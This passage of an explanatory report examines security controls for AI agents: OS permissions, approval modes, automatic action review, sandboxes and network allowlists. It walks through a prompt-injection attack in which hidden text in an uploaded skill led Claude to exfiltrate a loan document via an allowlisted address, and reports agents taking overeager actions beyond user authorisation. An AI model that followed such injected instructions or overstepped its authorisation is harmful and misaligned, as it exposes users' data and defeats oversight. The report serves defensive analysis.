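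Developers also have to end rented sessions properly, because an abandoned session might still be signed in to the customer's account. OpenAI tells them to set a time limit, close the session even if the task fails, and check the provider's dashboard if the clean-up does not work.

An operating system maker's privacy promises do not necessarily cover an agent that runs on the system. Apple guarantees that its AI cloud service, Private Cloud Compute, neither retains users' data nor lets Apple access it. Apple told developers in 2026 that these guarantees do not apply when an app sends the data to another company's model, such as Anthropic's or Google's. A Mac user who trusts Apple's handling of AI requests still needs to read the agent vendor's terms.

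### How the advice fits the advertised uses

The three vendors' main recommendations restrict different things. Anthropic's dedicated folder limits which local files the agent can read, but not its access to websites. OpenAI's logged-out mode keeps the agent out of online accounts but does not protect local files. Google goes further than either in its notice to developers, recommending against computer use for tasks that involve sensitive data or critical decisions, or where serious errors could not be corrected. Google describes the feature as a preview that may contain errors and security vulnerabilities.

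OpenAI also recommends narrow instructions. A request to review all emails and take "whatever action is needed" makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent than a request for one specific reply does. OpenAI acknowledges that narrow instructions make attacks harder but don't rule them out. An agent with a narrow task can also still read the whole mailbox.

A user who followed all of this advice would have to give up some of the tasks that the vendors promote. Google suggests using its tool for data entry and form filling, but many forms ask for personal details. In an example from Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Claude collects invoices from several suppliers' websites and builds a budget spreadsheet. Invoices are financial documents, and supplier websites usually require a login.

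In November 2026 Anthropic also began testing Personal Finance, which lets American subscribers link their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude. Linking an account to ask about balances is different from letting an agent browse a folder of bank statements, so the feature does not directly contradict Anthropic's advice on folders. Still, a user who sees both could reasonably conclude that Anthropic no longer considers financial data too sensitive for Claude.

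The promotional material can also make safe use look easier than it is. Anthropic said in *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) that Claude could open files and use the browser "with no setup required". But in its safety article, the company asks users to create a working folder, block sensitive applications and decide which websites Claude may visit.

The vendors have a reasonable case for leaving these decisions to users. Anthropic says it designed Cowork so that people could adjust it to their own risk tolerance and view of which sources are trustworthy. A freelancer's invoices may be both the most sensitive files on the computer and the reason for buying the product, so a ban on financial documents would make it useless to them. OpenAI similarly argued that Atlas's agent could help with everyday work because it used the "same space, context, and data" as the user, but acknowledged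 that this also gave attackers more to target.

This argument is most convincing for a dedicated folder, because the user can see exactly what the agent will get. It is weaker for computer use and old connectors. People can't weigh a risk sensibly if they don't know that a link may open an unapproved application, or if they have forgotten that a mailbox is still linked.

### What Apple and Microsoft let desktop agents reach

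The operating system has its own permissions, separate from the agent's settings. An app on a Mac needs the user's consent to read common locations such as the Desktop and Documents folders, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. Users can review these choices for each app, as Apple's *Control access to files and folders on Mac* explains. Wider access needs further permissions:

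| macOS permission | What an app can reach |
|---|---|
| Files & Folders | Particular locations, such as Desktop, Documents and Downloads |
| Full Disk Access | All files, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari, and Time Machine backups |
| Screen recording | Anything visible on the screen, and the system's audio |
| Device Control and Data Access (until macOS 27.2) | Email, contacts, photos, keystrokes, the screen and every other app |

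The description of Full Disk Access comes from Apple's user guide. MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024) reports that Apple's standard screen-recording prompt in 2024 warned that the app could capture "personal or sensitive information". *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes Apple's account of Device Control and Data Access, which was a single switch.

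These permissions can undo the choices a user makes in the agent's settings. If someone connects one folder there but has also given the app Full Disk Access, the operating system would let the app read everything, and only the vendor's software would restrict the agent to that folder.

Apple addressed this danger on 2 October 2026, when it promised additional controls on Full Disk Access. It said that the permission exists so that backup apps can work, but that some developers were using it in ways that exposed files, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding this. It expected the risks to "grow substantially" as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. Voorhees (2026) covered the announcement the same day in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, and the Mac developer Tsai (2026) quotes its main passages in *Unspecified Full Disk Access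 Screw Tightening*.

Meta's agent, Muse, uploaded the Messages database of Jason Aten, a journalist at *Inc.*, according to *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS* (Heer, 2026). Heer argues that Aten must have turned on Full Disk Access for this to happen, and says Aten has not acknowledged doing so. If Heer is right, the Mac's protections worked as designed, but Aten still did not expect the upload.

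The new controls appeared in a test version of macOS 27.3 on 16 November. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes how the default button is now "Choose Folders" when a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list. To grant full access, the user must click "Bypass System Protections", confirm each type of exposed data separately, and enter a password. In a support document that Heer quotes, Apple warns that an app with full access can "read, change, delete, and export this data without asking".

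Apple also split Device Control and Data Access in two. Accessibility is now meant for assistive technology, such as screen readers. Apps that automate other apps, which would include most desktop agents, need a permission called System & App Protection Override. Users can restrict it to particular apps, so an agent could control Mail but not Messages. This should help when a link opens an app the user never approved, because macOS could stop the agent from controlling it even if the vendor's own check failed.

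Users can also make an app ask each time it needs access, and an indicator in the menu bar shows when one app is controlling another. Some early testers complained that they could not dismiss the indicator (Pogorelec, 2026, *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents*). Permissions that users granted before the update remain valid, so an agent that already has Full Disk Access keeps it until the user turns it off.

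Tsai finds several gaps in the new design. An app still can't tell macOS which folders it needs, so its maker must write instructions and hope that users follow them. There is also no read-only option, so a user can't use these controls to let an agent analyse a folder of photographs without also letting it delete them. In October Tsai had complained that users could not see what an app did with its access.

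Heer worries that frightening warnings will lose their effect if harmless utilities trigger them too. He also expects Apple's assistant, Siri, not to face the same obstacles, which could steer people towards Apple's product. But he cites Federico Viticci of *MacStories*, who thinks folder-by-folder control may make people more willing to use agents from other companies, if companies such as Meta and OpenAI support it.

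Once an administrator turns on Microsoft's experimental agent features for Windows, agents can work in the Documents, Desktop, Downloads and Pictures folders, according to Komando. Many people keep nearly all their personal files there, so this access is much broader than the dedicated folder Anthropic recommends. Komando advises Windows users who don't need the features to switch them off. She tells Mac users to deny AI apps Full Disk Access, Accessibility and Screen Recording. That is safer than anything the vendors recommend, but it prevents most computer use because the agent can't see the screen or control other apps.

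## Permissions and human approval

Once an agent can see the screen and control an application, something has to decide whether each action goes ahead. Current products combine several arrangements:

- Permission for an application: the user approves a mail program once, and the agent can then work in it.
- Approval of each action: the agent pauses until the user allows or denies the next step.
- Automatic screening: a model reviews each proposed action and blocks those it judges unsafe.
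- A standing rule: the user decides in advance that a tool may always run, or never.
- No check at all.

Permission for an application is coarse, since permission to use a mail program covers both reading messages and sending them. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid risky steps during computer use, such as transferring funds, but tells users not to treat this training as a substitute for blocking sensitive apps. Standing rules are most dependable when they forbid something. For example, Anthropic says that a rule denying a tool in Claude Code applies in every mode, even the one that skips permission checks.

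### Claude Cowork's three modes

Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes three modes. In Manual, Claude pauses and the user chooses Allow or Deny. In Auto, an automated check reviews actions for signs of data theft, prompt injection or other trouble, and blocks any it considers unsafe. Claude then looks for a safer route or asks the user, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking about each step. In Skip, Claude doesn't pause and nothing checks its actions.

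Users can also choose a setting for each connector tool, so what happens depends on both the mode and the setting.

| Tool setting | Manual | Auto | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs without the check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive | Runs |
| Needs approval | Claude asks | Runs unless the check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Claude asks | Claude asks | Claude asks |
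| Blocked | Denied | Denied | Denied |

The label "Needs approval" is misleading in Auto mode, because the user may never see a prompt. Auto is becoming the default on every paid plan except Enterprise, so someone who never chose a mode could stop seeing prompts before Claude sends an email.

In Auto, a tool set to "Always allow" skips the automated check as well as the user's approval. A deletion tool may still be checked, depending on how its connector labels it.

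Anthropic suggests setting a tool that sends email to "Always ask". This setting covers only that tool, and Claude may be able to get the same information through another. If the user later clicks "Always allow" in a prompt, even on a phone, that overrides the setting.

A separate safeguard, deletion protection, requires Claude by default to get the user's explicit permission before permanently deleting a file. But Anthropic warns that this protection does not cover computer use. If a user has approved the computer's file manager, Claude could delete files there by clicking, without triggering the prompt. Anthropic also describes the protection only in terms of deletion, so users shouldn't expect a prompt when Claude overwrites a good spreadsheet with a bad one.

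It is less clear how much of computer use the automated check covers. Anthropic warns in its safety article that Claude clicks and types on the screen without the permission checks that apply to other Cowork tools. But Anthropic also explains in its introduction to Cowork that the automated check has access to the latest screenshot when Claude uses the computer, which implies that it reviews at least some of these actions. A cautious user should assume the weaker protection described in the safety article.

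Anthropic recommends Manual for tasks that involve sensitive files or accounts, tasks that use unfamiliar tools or websites, and tasks where mistakes would be hard to undo. It asks users to watch for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files they never mentioned, but doesn't expect them to verify every command.

### Google's safety categories

Google's developer tool sorts risky actions by subject. Its current models have seven built-in categories:

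| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Financial transactions | Payments, checkout and regulated goods |
| Sensitive data modification | Changes to health, financial or government records |
| Communication tool | Emails, chat messages and drafts |
| Account creation | New accounts on websites |
| Data modification | Changes to files, data sharing and deletion |
| User consent management | Cookie banners and privacy prompts |
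| Legal terms and agreements | Terms of service and binding contracts |

When the safety system requires confirmation for a purchase, instead of allowing or blocking it, the developer's client should show the user the reason and wait for an answer. If the user agrees, the client performs the click and reports the consent to the model. Otherwise, it ends the run.

In Google's sample code, the function that should ask the user for confirmation prints the reason and immediately returns "CONTINUE". This is clearly a placeholder, but if a developer copied it unchanged, the code would approve every action Google had flagged for confirmation without asking the user.

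Developers can switch off individual categories, although the model may still request confirmation in some cases. Google's example switches off "data modification" so that an agent can archive old logs. That category also covers deletion and data sharing, so switching it off removes more protection than the task requires.

Google also supplies sample instructions saying that the model should complete all the preparatory steps, including filling in the form, and ask the user for confirmation just before the final irreversible action, such as clicking "Send". The user can then see the finished message and its recipient. But by then the agent has already typed the data into the page, which OpenAI counts as transmitting it. Google's instructions partly address this by requiring separate confirmation before the model reveals identifiers such as a bank account number.

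### Tying approval to the exact action

Suppose the client asks a user to approve a click on "Save draft". While the user reads the prompt, a banner loads and pushes the buttons down, so "Send" is now where "Save draft" was. If the user approves and the client clicks the original position, it sends the message. Asking a person makes this error more likely because people take longer to answer than software does.

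OpenAI guards against it in the practice exercise with the fictional parcel:

1. The model proposes a left click at a particular position.
2. The client locates the "Show pickup details" control and approves the click only if the position is inside it.
3. Just before clicking, the client locates the control again and repeats the test.
4. If the control has moved away from that position, the client stops with an error.

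This recheck confirms where the click will land but not what it will do, so a hostile page could leave a button in place and change its effect. For an email, a sound approval would have to cover the recipient, the text and the attachments, and the client would need to request approval again if any of them changed.

The same command can have different effects in different projects. Programmers often type "make clean" to delete temporary files, but a file in the project determines what the command deletes. It may remove only temporary files in one project but also delete the source code in another. Anyone who approves the command from its text alone cannot tell which will happen.

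Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tried showing the approver a command's effects instead. Their system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with the network off, and gives another model a short report of what changed. If that model objects, Caper restores the snapshot. They tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files. The share of tasks that ended in harm was 62.7% with Claude Code's own automatic check and 6.9% with Caper in its place.

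The reports also reduced false alarms. Caper's approver blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the same tasks without them and 1.0% with them. But Caper works only where the system can undo an action, which rules out sending an email or making a purchase on a live website. Wu and colleagues also did not test it against attackers who adapt to it.

### Run limits and outcome checks

OpenAI tells developers to require confirmation before purchases, data transmission, destructive changes and other actions that are hard to reverse. It also advises them to limit a run's steps, time or cost, let the user cancel, and check the actual outcome instead of relying on the model's final answer.

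The parcel exercise makes at most six requests to the model. Before reporting success, the client checks that the pickup details are open. In a longer OpenAI sample, the program stops after 20 responses and shows an error message with instructions for the developer to inspect the last result. Google's sample loop stops after five turns, but closes the browser without reporting that the task is unfinished. Someone using an agent built that way might not know whether a booking had gone through.

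A step limit restricts how long a stuck or wandering agent can run, but six steps are enough to send a harmful email. An outcome check usually finds damage after it has happened. OpenAI's booking demonstration therefore requires approval before the agent submits the reservation and checks the saved details afterward.

### How carefully people read approval prompts

Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a newer figure of 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the prompts probably concerned harmless commands. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do refuse some kinds of request.

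In a controlled experiment, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. Claude Code's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers also paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage their own projects, but the difference is so large that this is unlikely to explain all of it.

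The results also suggest that a tired reviewer adds little to an automatic check. The check alone would have stopped 937 of the 1,053 commands. Testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so having both review every command would have stopped 943.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions. Many users have standing rules that let any Python script run, which is nearly the same as allowing any command. Claude Code's auto mode ignores these broad rules, so the commands are still checked, whereas Cowork's auto mode follows "Always allow" for most connector tools.

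Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the overall direction of the task instead of judging each step. Anthropic cautions that this works only for people who are technical and attentive enough to notice when an agent goes off course, and that it gets harder as agents write more complex commands or work in teams.

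### How well automatic screening works

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, some actions skip the check, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. For the rest, a fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the case before making a final decision.

The check receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations so that Claude can't use them to get an action approved. It also removes tool results, because they may contain hidden hostile instructions. As a result, the check may lack information about what an action will affect. If Claude proposes cancelling "job abc123", for example, the check can't determine whose job that is.

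In Anthropic's original tests, the check missed 17% of overeager actions, meaning steps that go beyond what the user authorised, and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, if an agent takes 10,000 actions and 20 are overeager, the check would miss about 3 of the 20 and block about 40 harmless actions. Most of its 57 or so interventions would therefore be false alarms. The fast filter alone would miss only about one overeager action, but it would block roughly 850 harmless ones.

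The 17% miss rate comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user may ask Claude to "clean up" some work without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the agent's sandbox and needed no review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

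The OpenAI reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overeager behavior. Trębacz and colleagues caution that red-teamers still misled it, and that harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach it.

Anthropic's newer results are better than its original ones, though the tests differ. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check with artificial cases and shared some of the successful attacks, which Anthropic used to strengthen it. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

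Independent researchers found much weaker performance on vague requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 software maintenance tasks. A typical request was to delete old files for a range of projects, without saying to delete only the user's own.

| Test of automatic screening | Bad actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
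|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | 17% | 0.4% |
| Trębacz and colleagues, artificial overeager actions | 9.7% | About 0.9% of those needing review |
| Anthropic, commands from the tester experiment | 11% | Not reported |
| Anthropic, Apollo's attacks after strengthening | 7% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 93% | 10% |
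| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

Each test defined a bad action differently, so these percentages can't be used as a ranking. Yang and colleagues used a benchmark that deliberately leaves permissions ambiguous, and 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that no reviewer could have known, because they appeared in neither the request nor the tools' results. But real users also leave out such details, so the low percentages in the vendors' tests may be too optimistic for everyday requests.

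Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment still got through. The vendors are nevertheless moving towards automatic screening. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. A downloaded project's settings can't turn auto mode on, so they can't relax the checks of someone who prefers manual approval.

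### Narrow instructions

Anthropic and OpenAI both advise users to give specific instructions, which leave hostile text less room to redirect the agent. Yang and colleagues found that clear requests also help the agent and its reviewer recognise what the user has permitted.

The researchers added one sentence to each request, stating which part of the system the agent could change, whose objects it could change and which software those objects had to belong to. They then resubmitted the same recorded actions to each product's check. The miss rates fell from between 67% and 92% to between 8% and 26%, and the checks also blocked fewer permitted actions. When the three agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs.

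The request "tidy my Downloads folder" doesn't specify which files a desktop agent may touch or what it may do to them. A narrower request would specify both and make the result easy to check, such as "Move the PDF invoices from 2025 into the Invoices folder. Don't delete or rename anything, and leave other files alone."

Yang and colleagues took the missing rules from the benchmark's answers, which real users don't have. A user may not know which files a colleague owns, or may forget an exception. The researchers also did not test whether explicit limits stop an attacker who adapts to the checks. Some checks also failed to enforce limits they had identified. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because the likely damage seemed small.

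### When to ask a person

The best argument for human approval is that only users know what they want. An automatic check can detect that an agent is about to email a contract, but it may have no record that the client asked for a different version. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves, and it acknowledges that auto mode may be worse than manual approval for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

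The argument against approval prompts is that they can shift blame to users without giving them real control. Vendors hold users responsible for what their agents do, and clicking "Allow" makes it look as though the user made an informed choice. In the experiment with professional testers, 86% of those who saw a clearly dangerous command approved it. An office worker is even less likely to recognise a command that searches for certain files and deletes them all.

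On this evidence, approval is worth asking for when the action is rare, consequential and easy to understand. Most people can judge "Send this contract to Maria Lopez?" if the prompt shows the attachment and the address, but they can't usefully judge dozens of technical commands an hour. Anthropic's engineers argue that when a decision needs expertise the typical user lacks, administrators should set a fixed boundary that no prompt can override.

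## Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox makes some actions impossible, whatever the model proposes or the user clicks. If an agent's environment holds no passwords, for example, nobody can steal them through the agent. Anthropic advises builders to restrict the environment first and work on the model's behaviour second. Its products use different designs because it matches the strength of isolation to how well the user can judge what the agent is about to do.

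### Isolation designs

When Claude runs code in an ordinary chat, it uses a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. A program called gVisor stands between the container's software and the core of the host's operating system. Anthropic's main concern is to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers from accessing one another's data. The container's files last only as long as the session. It has no access to the user's computer, so Claude can do little with a user's files unless the user uploads them.

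Claude Code needs the programmer's files and tools, so it runs on the programmer's machine. At launch, Claude could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to these permission prompts. Anthropic then added a sandbox built on operating system restrictions (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux). Commands inside it can read files and write within the project folder, but have no network access by default. The number of permission prompts fell by 84%.

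That figure measures interruptions, not attacks prevented. Someone who would have seen 50 prompts would now see eight. This may help, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. The sandbox still lets commands read many files, so protection against data theft depends heavily on the network block. A privileged process outside the sandbox also decides for each command whether to apply the restrictions, and a persuasive prompt injection or a user's careless click can cause it to run a command without them.

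Anthropic didn't expect Cowork's office users to judge commands, so the first version of Cowork ran inside a full virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux system. Outside the virtual machine, it could access only the folder the user had selected and Claude's settings folder. Passwords stayed in the computer's keychain. Anthropic also included a choice between read-only access, full access, and access without deletion, which gives finer control than macOS offers.

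In that version, even the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, so no program outside it had the authority to grant an exception. But Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved local connectors out, partly because some had to communicate with other programs on the computer, such as databases.

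Anthropic considers the reduction in security from moving the loop minimal, because the virtual machine still restricts the code Claude runs. This may understate the reduction, because in local sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, reading and writing in connected folders now happens outside the virtual machine, under the control of the app's own permission checks. Anthropic's engineers report that standard components such as hypervisors, which run virtual machines, have held up across their products, while the parts they wrote themselves have failed.

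In a cloud session, the loop and the code run in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. The sandbox can't reach Anthropic's internal systems, and the credentials it holds expire within hours. Anthropic's servers make connector calls separately, so connector credentials never enter the sandbox. An attacker who took over the sandbox could not copy the credentials for the user's mailbox, but might still get Claude to request messages through the connector while the session lasted.

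Code that broke out of a virtual machine on a laptop would be on the same machine as the user's files, whereas code that broke out of a cloud sandbox would be on Anthropic's infrastructure, which the company says it keeps separate from its corporate and research systems.

A dedicated browser profile, such as the one in Cowork's built-in browser, separates logins rather than code. Anthropic's *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* promotes Claude in Chrome, which lacks that separation, for supplier portals, internal dashboards and forms behind a login.

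Anthropic blocks some high-risk sites in both browsers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, the default blocks cover banking and adult sites but not healthcare portals, password managers or the consoles that control cloud services.

| Design | Example | What it confines | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary server container | Code in Claude chat | Code and its working files | Connectors |
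| Operating-system sandbox | Claude Code | Where commands can write and connect | Most reading, and commands exempted from the sandbox |
| Local virtual machine | Cowork's local sessions | Commands and code | Agent loop, file tools, local connectors |
| Isolated cloud session | Cowork's cloud sessions | Agent loop and code | Connected folders, connectors, browser, screen |
| Dedicated browser profile | Cowork's built-in browser | Logins and tabs | Accounts the user signs in to there |

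### Cowork's move to the cloud

According to its *Release notes*, Anthropic launched Cowork, with its local virtual machine, on 12 January 2026. It introduced cloud sessions on 7 July, along with web and phone versions. Android Authority reported that the cloud became the default, but that users could switch back to local processing in the desktop app.

On 6 October Anthropic removed that choice from its individual plans, Pro, Max and Ultra. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* explains that anyone still set to "Only on your computer" moves to the cloud the next time they open the app, sees a notice and can't switch back. Their scheduled tasks move too, but other tasks they had already started don't. For new local work, Anthropic directs people to Claude Code, so an office worker who wants to keep files on their own computer has to use a programmers' tool with protections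 designed for people who can read commands.

The move also affects memory. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that cloud sessions use and add to Claude's memory from chats, while local sessions don't use it. Injected text can therefore also persist in that memory. Users can turn memory off for a task before starting it.

Companies have more choice over where sessions run. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* states that sessions can run in the cloud or on the employee's computer. On Team plans, cloud sessions are on by default, and an owner can turn them off. On Enterprise plans, they are off until an owner turns them on and grants access to a group of employees. Organisations that apply Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, to local Cowork can't use cloud sessions.

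Local sessions on company plans keep the divided design, with the agent loop on the computer and code in the virtual machine, where ordinary security software can't monitor it. But Anthropic is merging chat and Cowork into a single product, and tasks in the merged version always run in the cloud. Anthropic is also gradually bringing computer use to Team and Enterprise plans, and in Cowork it works only in the merged version. A company that wants Cowork to operate its employees' screens must therefore use cloud sessions.

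### Microsoft's separate account for agents

Anthropic's computer use takes place on the user's own screen. Microsoft's agent workspace gives the agent a separate account and Windows session, which limits what it can see of the user's desktop. Because applications in the workspace run under the agent's account, Microsoft can distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. A browser opened there shouldn't start with the user's logins.

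File access is less strict. By default, Windows asks for consent when an agent wants to use six personal folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the preview that Microsoft described in December 2025, users could choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow" for each agent, but the choice covered all six folders together, so a user who wanted help with one invoice in Downloads also had to give the agent access to Pictures. The agent can also use any application installed for all users and any folder that all users share.

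Microsoft has since begun offering similar isolation to other companies' agents. *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let developers set limits that Windows enforces. Process isolation restricts the files and network addresses that code can use, much like Claude Code's sandbox. Session isolation separates the agent's desktop, clipboard and input devices from the user's, so the agent can't type into the user's windows or read what the user has copied.

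Session isolation suits a computer-use agent better, but Microsoft said in June that the initial release would support only non-interactive sessions, which are better suited to background jobs than to clicking through applications. Microsoft also plans small virtual machines for riskier work, and cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

Microsoft made MXC generally available in October, according to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026). The company's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent updating a website. The agent may change the website's files and read the live server's settings, but it can't change those settings, even if it decides that would be the fastest way to finish. The limits are outside the agent's control, so it can't grant itself more access. However, they depend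 on the developer's list of what the agent may access, and listing the whole Documents folder would leave very little of it protected.

### How egress control works

Even a well-isolated agent can leak data if its code can contact any address on the internet. Egress control, which limits outgoing traffic, usually relies on a proxy and an allowlist of approved destinations. The proxy is a program that all traffic leaving the sandbox must pass through, and it blocks requests to any address that isn't on the list.

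This protection doesn't depend on anyone recognising an attack, so it suits cases like Anthropic's red-team exercise, in which a pasted prompt led to the theft of cloud credentials.

In Cowork's cloud sessions, the proxy is outside the sandbox, and code inside can't reconfigure or bypass it. Enterprise organisations start with no network access. Changes to the settings take effect only in new sessions, so an administrator who tightens them during an attack also has to stop any running sessions.

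### The theft through an approved address

Two days after Cowork's launch, the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could steal files through an address on the allowlist. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the demonstration:

1. A user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents.
2. The user uploads a file found online that appears to be a "skill", a set of reusable instructions for Claude. It contains hidden text.
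3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the skill, and Claude reads the hidden instructions.
4. Following them, Claude sends a loan document to Anthropic's own file storage service, using an access key that belongs to the attacker's account.
5. The proxy finds Anthropic's address on the allowlist and lets the request through. The document arrives in the attacker's account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

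Cowork never asked the user for approval. The document contained financial figures and parts of social security numbers.

The proxy allowed the traffic because Cowork needs to contact Anthropic to work. The proxy checked where the request was going but not whose account would receive the file. Anthropic's engineers acknowledge that the data got out even though the sandbox worked as designed.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for the main demonstration. In a separate test, a malicious guide for software developers caused the stronger Opus 4.5 to send out customer records the same way. These demonstrations don't measure how often the attack succeeds, but they show that using a stronger model is not enough to prevent it.

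The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the weakness in Claude's chat product to Anthropic before Cowork existed, and PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025 but places it in Claude Code rather than the chat product.

When Anthropic launched Cowork, it told users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". PromptArmor agreed with Willison that this was unfair to non-programmers. The criticism is sound because a user who noticed the upload would have seen a request to Anthropic, the product's maker.

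Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It intercepts requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the credential issued to that session, so a request with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the check inside the virtual machine because its servers couldn't tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer.

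That fix is part of the local design. Anthropic's architecture overview describes a proxy for cloud sessions that filters destinations, but it doesn't mention a check on the receiving account. Such a check may well exist, but a buyer would have to ask Anthropic.

Anthropic now regards each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function at that address. Suppose a company approves a code-sharing site so that its agent can download software. The site may also let anyone with an account upload files or post public comments, and an injected instruction could make the agent send data out either way. A safer rule would also specify which account the agent may use and whether it may upload. Blocking uploads still wouldn't stop leaks through web addresses, as in the attack that spelled out a user's name.

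### Traffic the network settings miss

Anthropic warns that Cowork's network settings, including "no network access", don't apply to web search, web fetch (the tool that opens a page by its address) or connectors, including Claude in Chrome. The Cloud Security Alliance calls the exemption for the web tools "documented but easy to miss" and recommends turning web search off unless a team needs it.

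| Activity | Do Cowork's network settings apply? | Another control |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the sandbox | Yes | None needed for this purpose |
| Web search | No | An owner can turn it off |
| Web fetch | No, according to Anthropic's safety advice | Limited to search results and addresses the user has shared |
| Connectors | No | Permissions for each connector and tool |
| Claude in Chrome | No | An owner can turn it off or block sites |

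Web fetch is exempt because, according to Anthropic, it runs on the company's servers, so its requests never pass through the sandbox's proxy. The limit on addresses makes it harder for an attacker to get Claude to make up an address that contains stolen data.

Anthropic's articles contradict each other on whether the restriction covers web fetch in local sessions. Its article for Team and Enterprise customers exempts web fetch without distinguishing between local and cloud sessions. Its architecture overview says that web fetches in local sessions run on the employee's computer under the organisation's network settings, as does the older *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, which covers only the local design. An organisation that relies on the restriction should test it with an address that isn't on its allowlist.

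Extending the allowlist to web fetches is technically possible, since Anthropic already does this when a company runs Cowork with a model hosted by a provider the company chooses.

### Settings that ran before consent, and links out of folders

A boundary can also fail because the software reads hostile material before the boundary is in place. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws of this kind in Claude Code. The simplest affected programmers who downloaded someone else's project to review it. The project could include a settings file with a command for Claude Code to run at startup. Claude Code read that file before showing the prompt "Do you trust this folder?", so the attacker's command ran before the programmer could answer.

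The model was not involved, so training it to resist injection would not have helped. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by not reading or running a folder's settings until the user had agreed to trust the folder. It advises other builders to treat a newly opened project like a request from the internet.

Folder limits can also fail because a folder can contain a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location on the disk. If an approved folder called Invoices contains a link named "summary" that leads to the user's private documents, software that checks only whether the name is inside Invoices will allow access. It will then follow the link to the private documents when it opens the file.

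The software has to find out where the link leads, then check whether that location is inside the approved folder. Anthropic describes skipping the first step as a pitfall for builders, but doesn't report an attack that exploited it. Anyone assessing an agent can test for it harmlessly with a link to a dummy file.

### Real accounts and real screens

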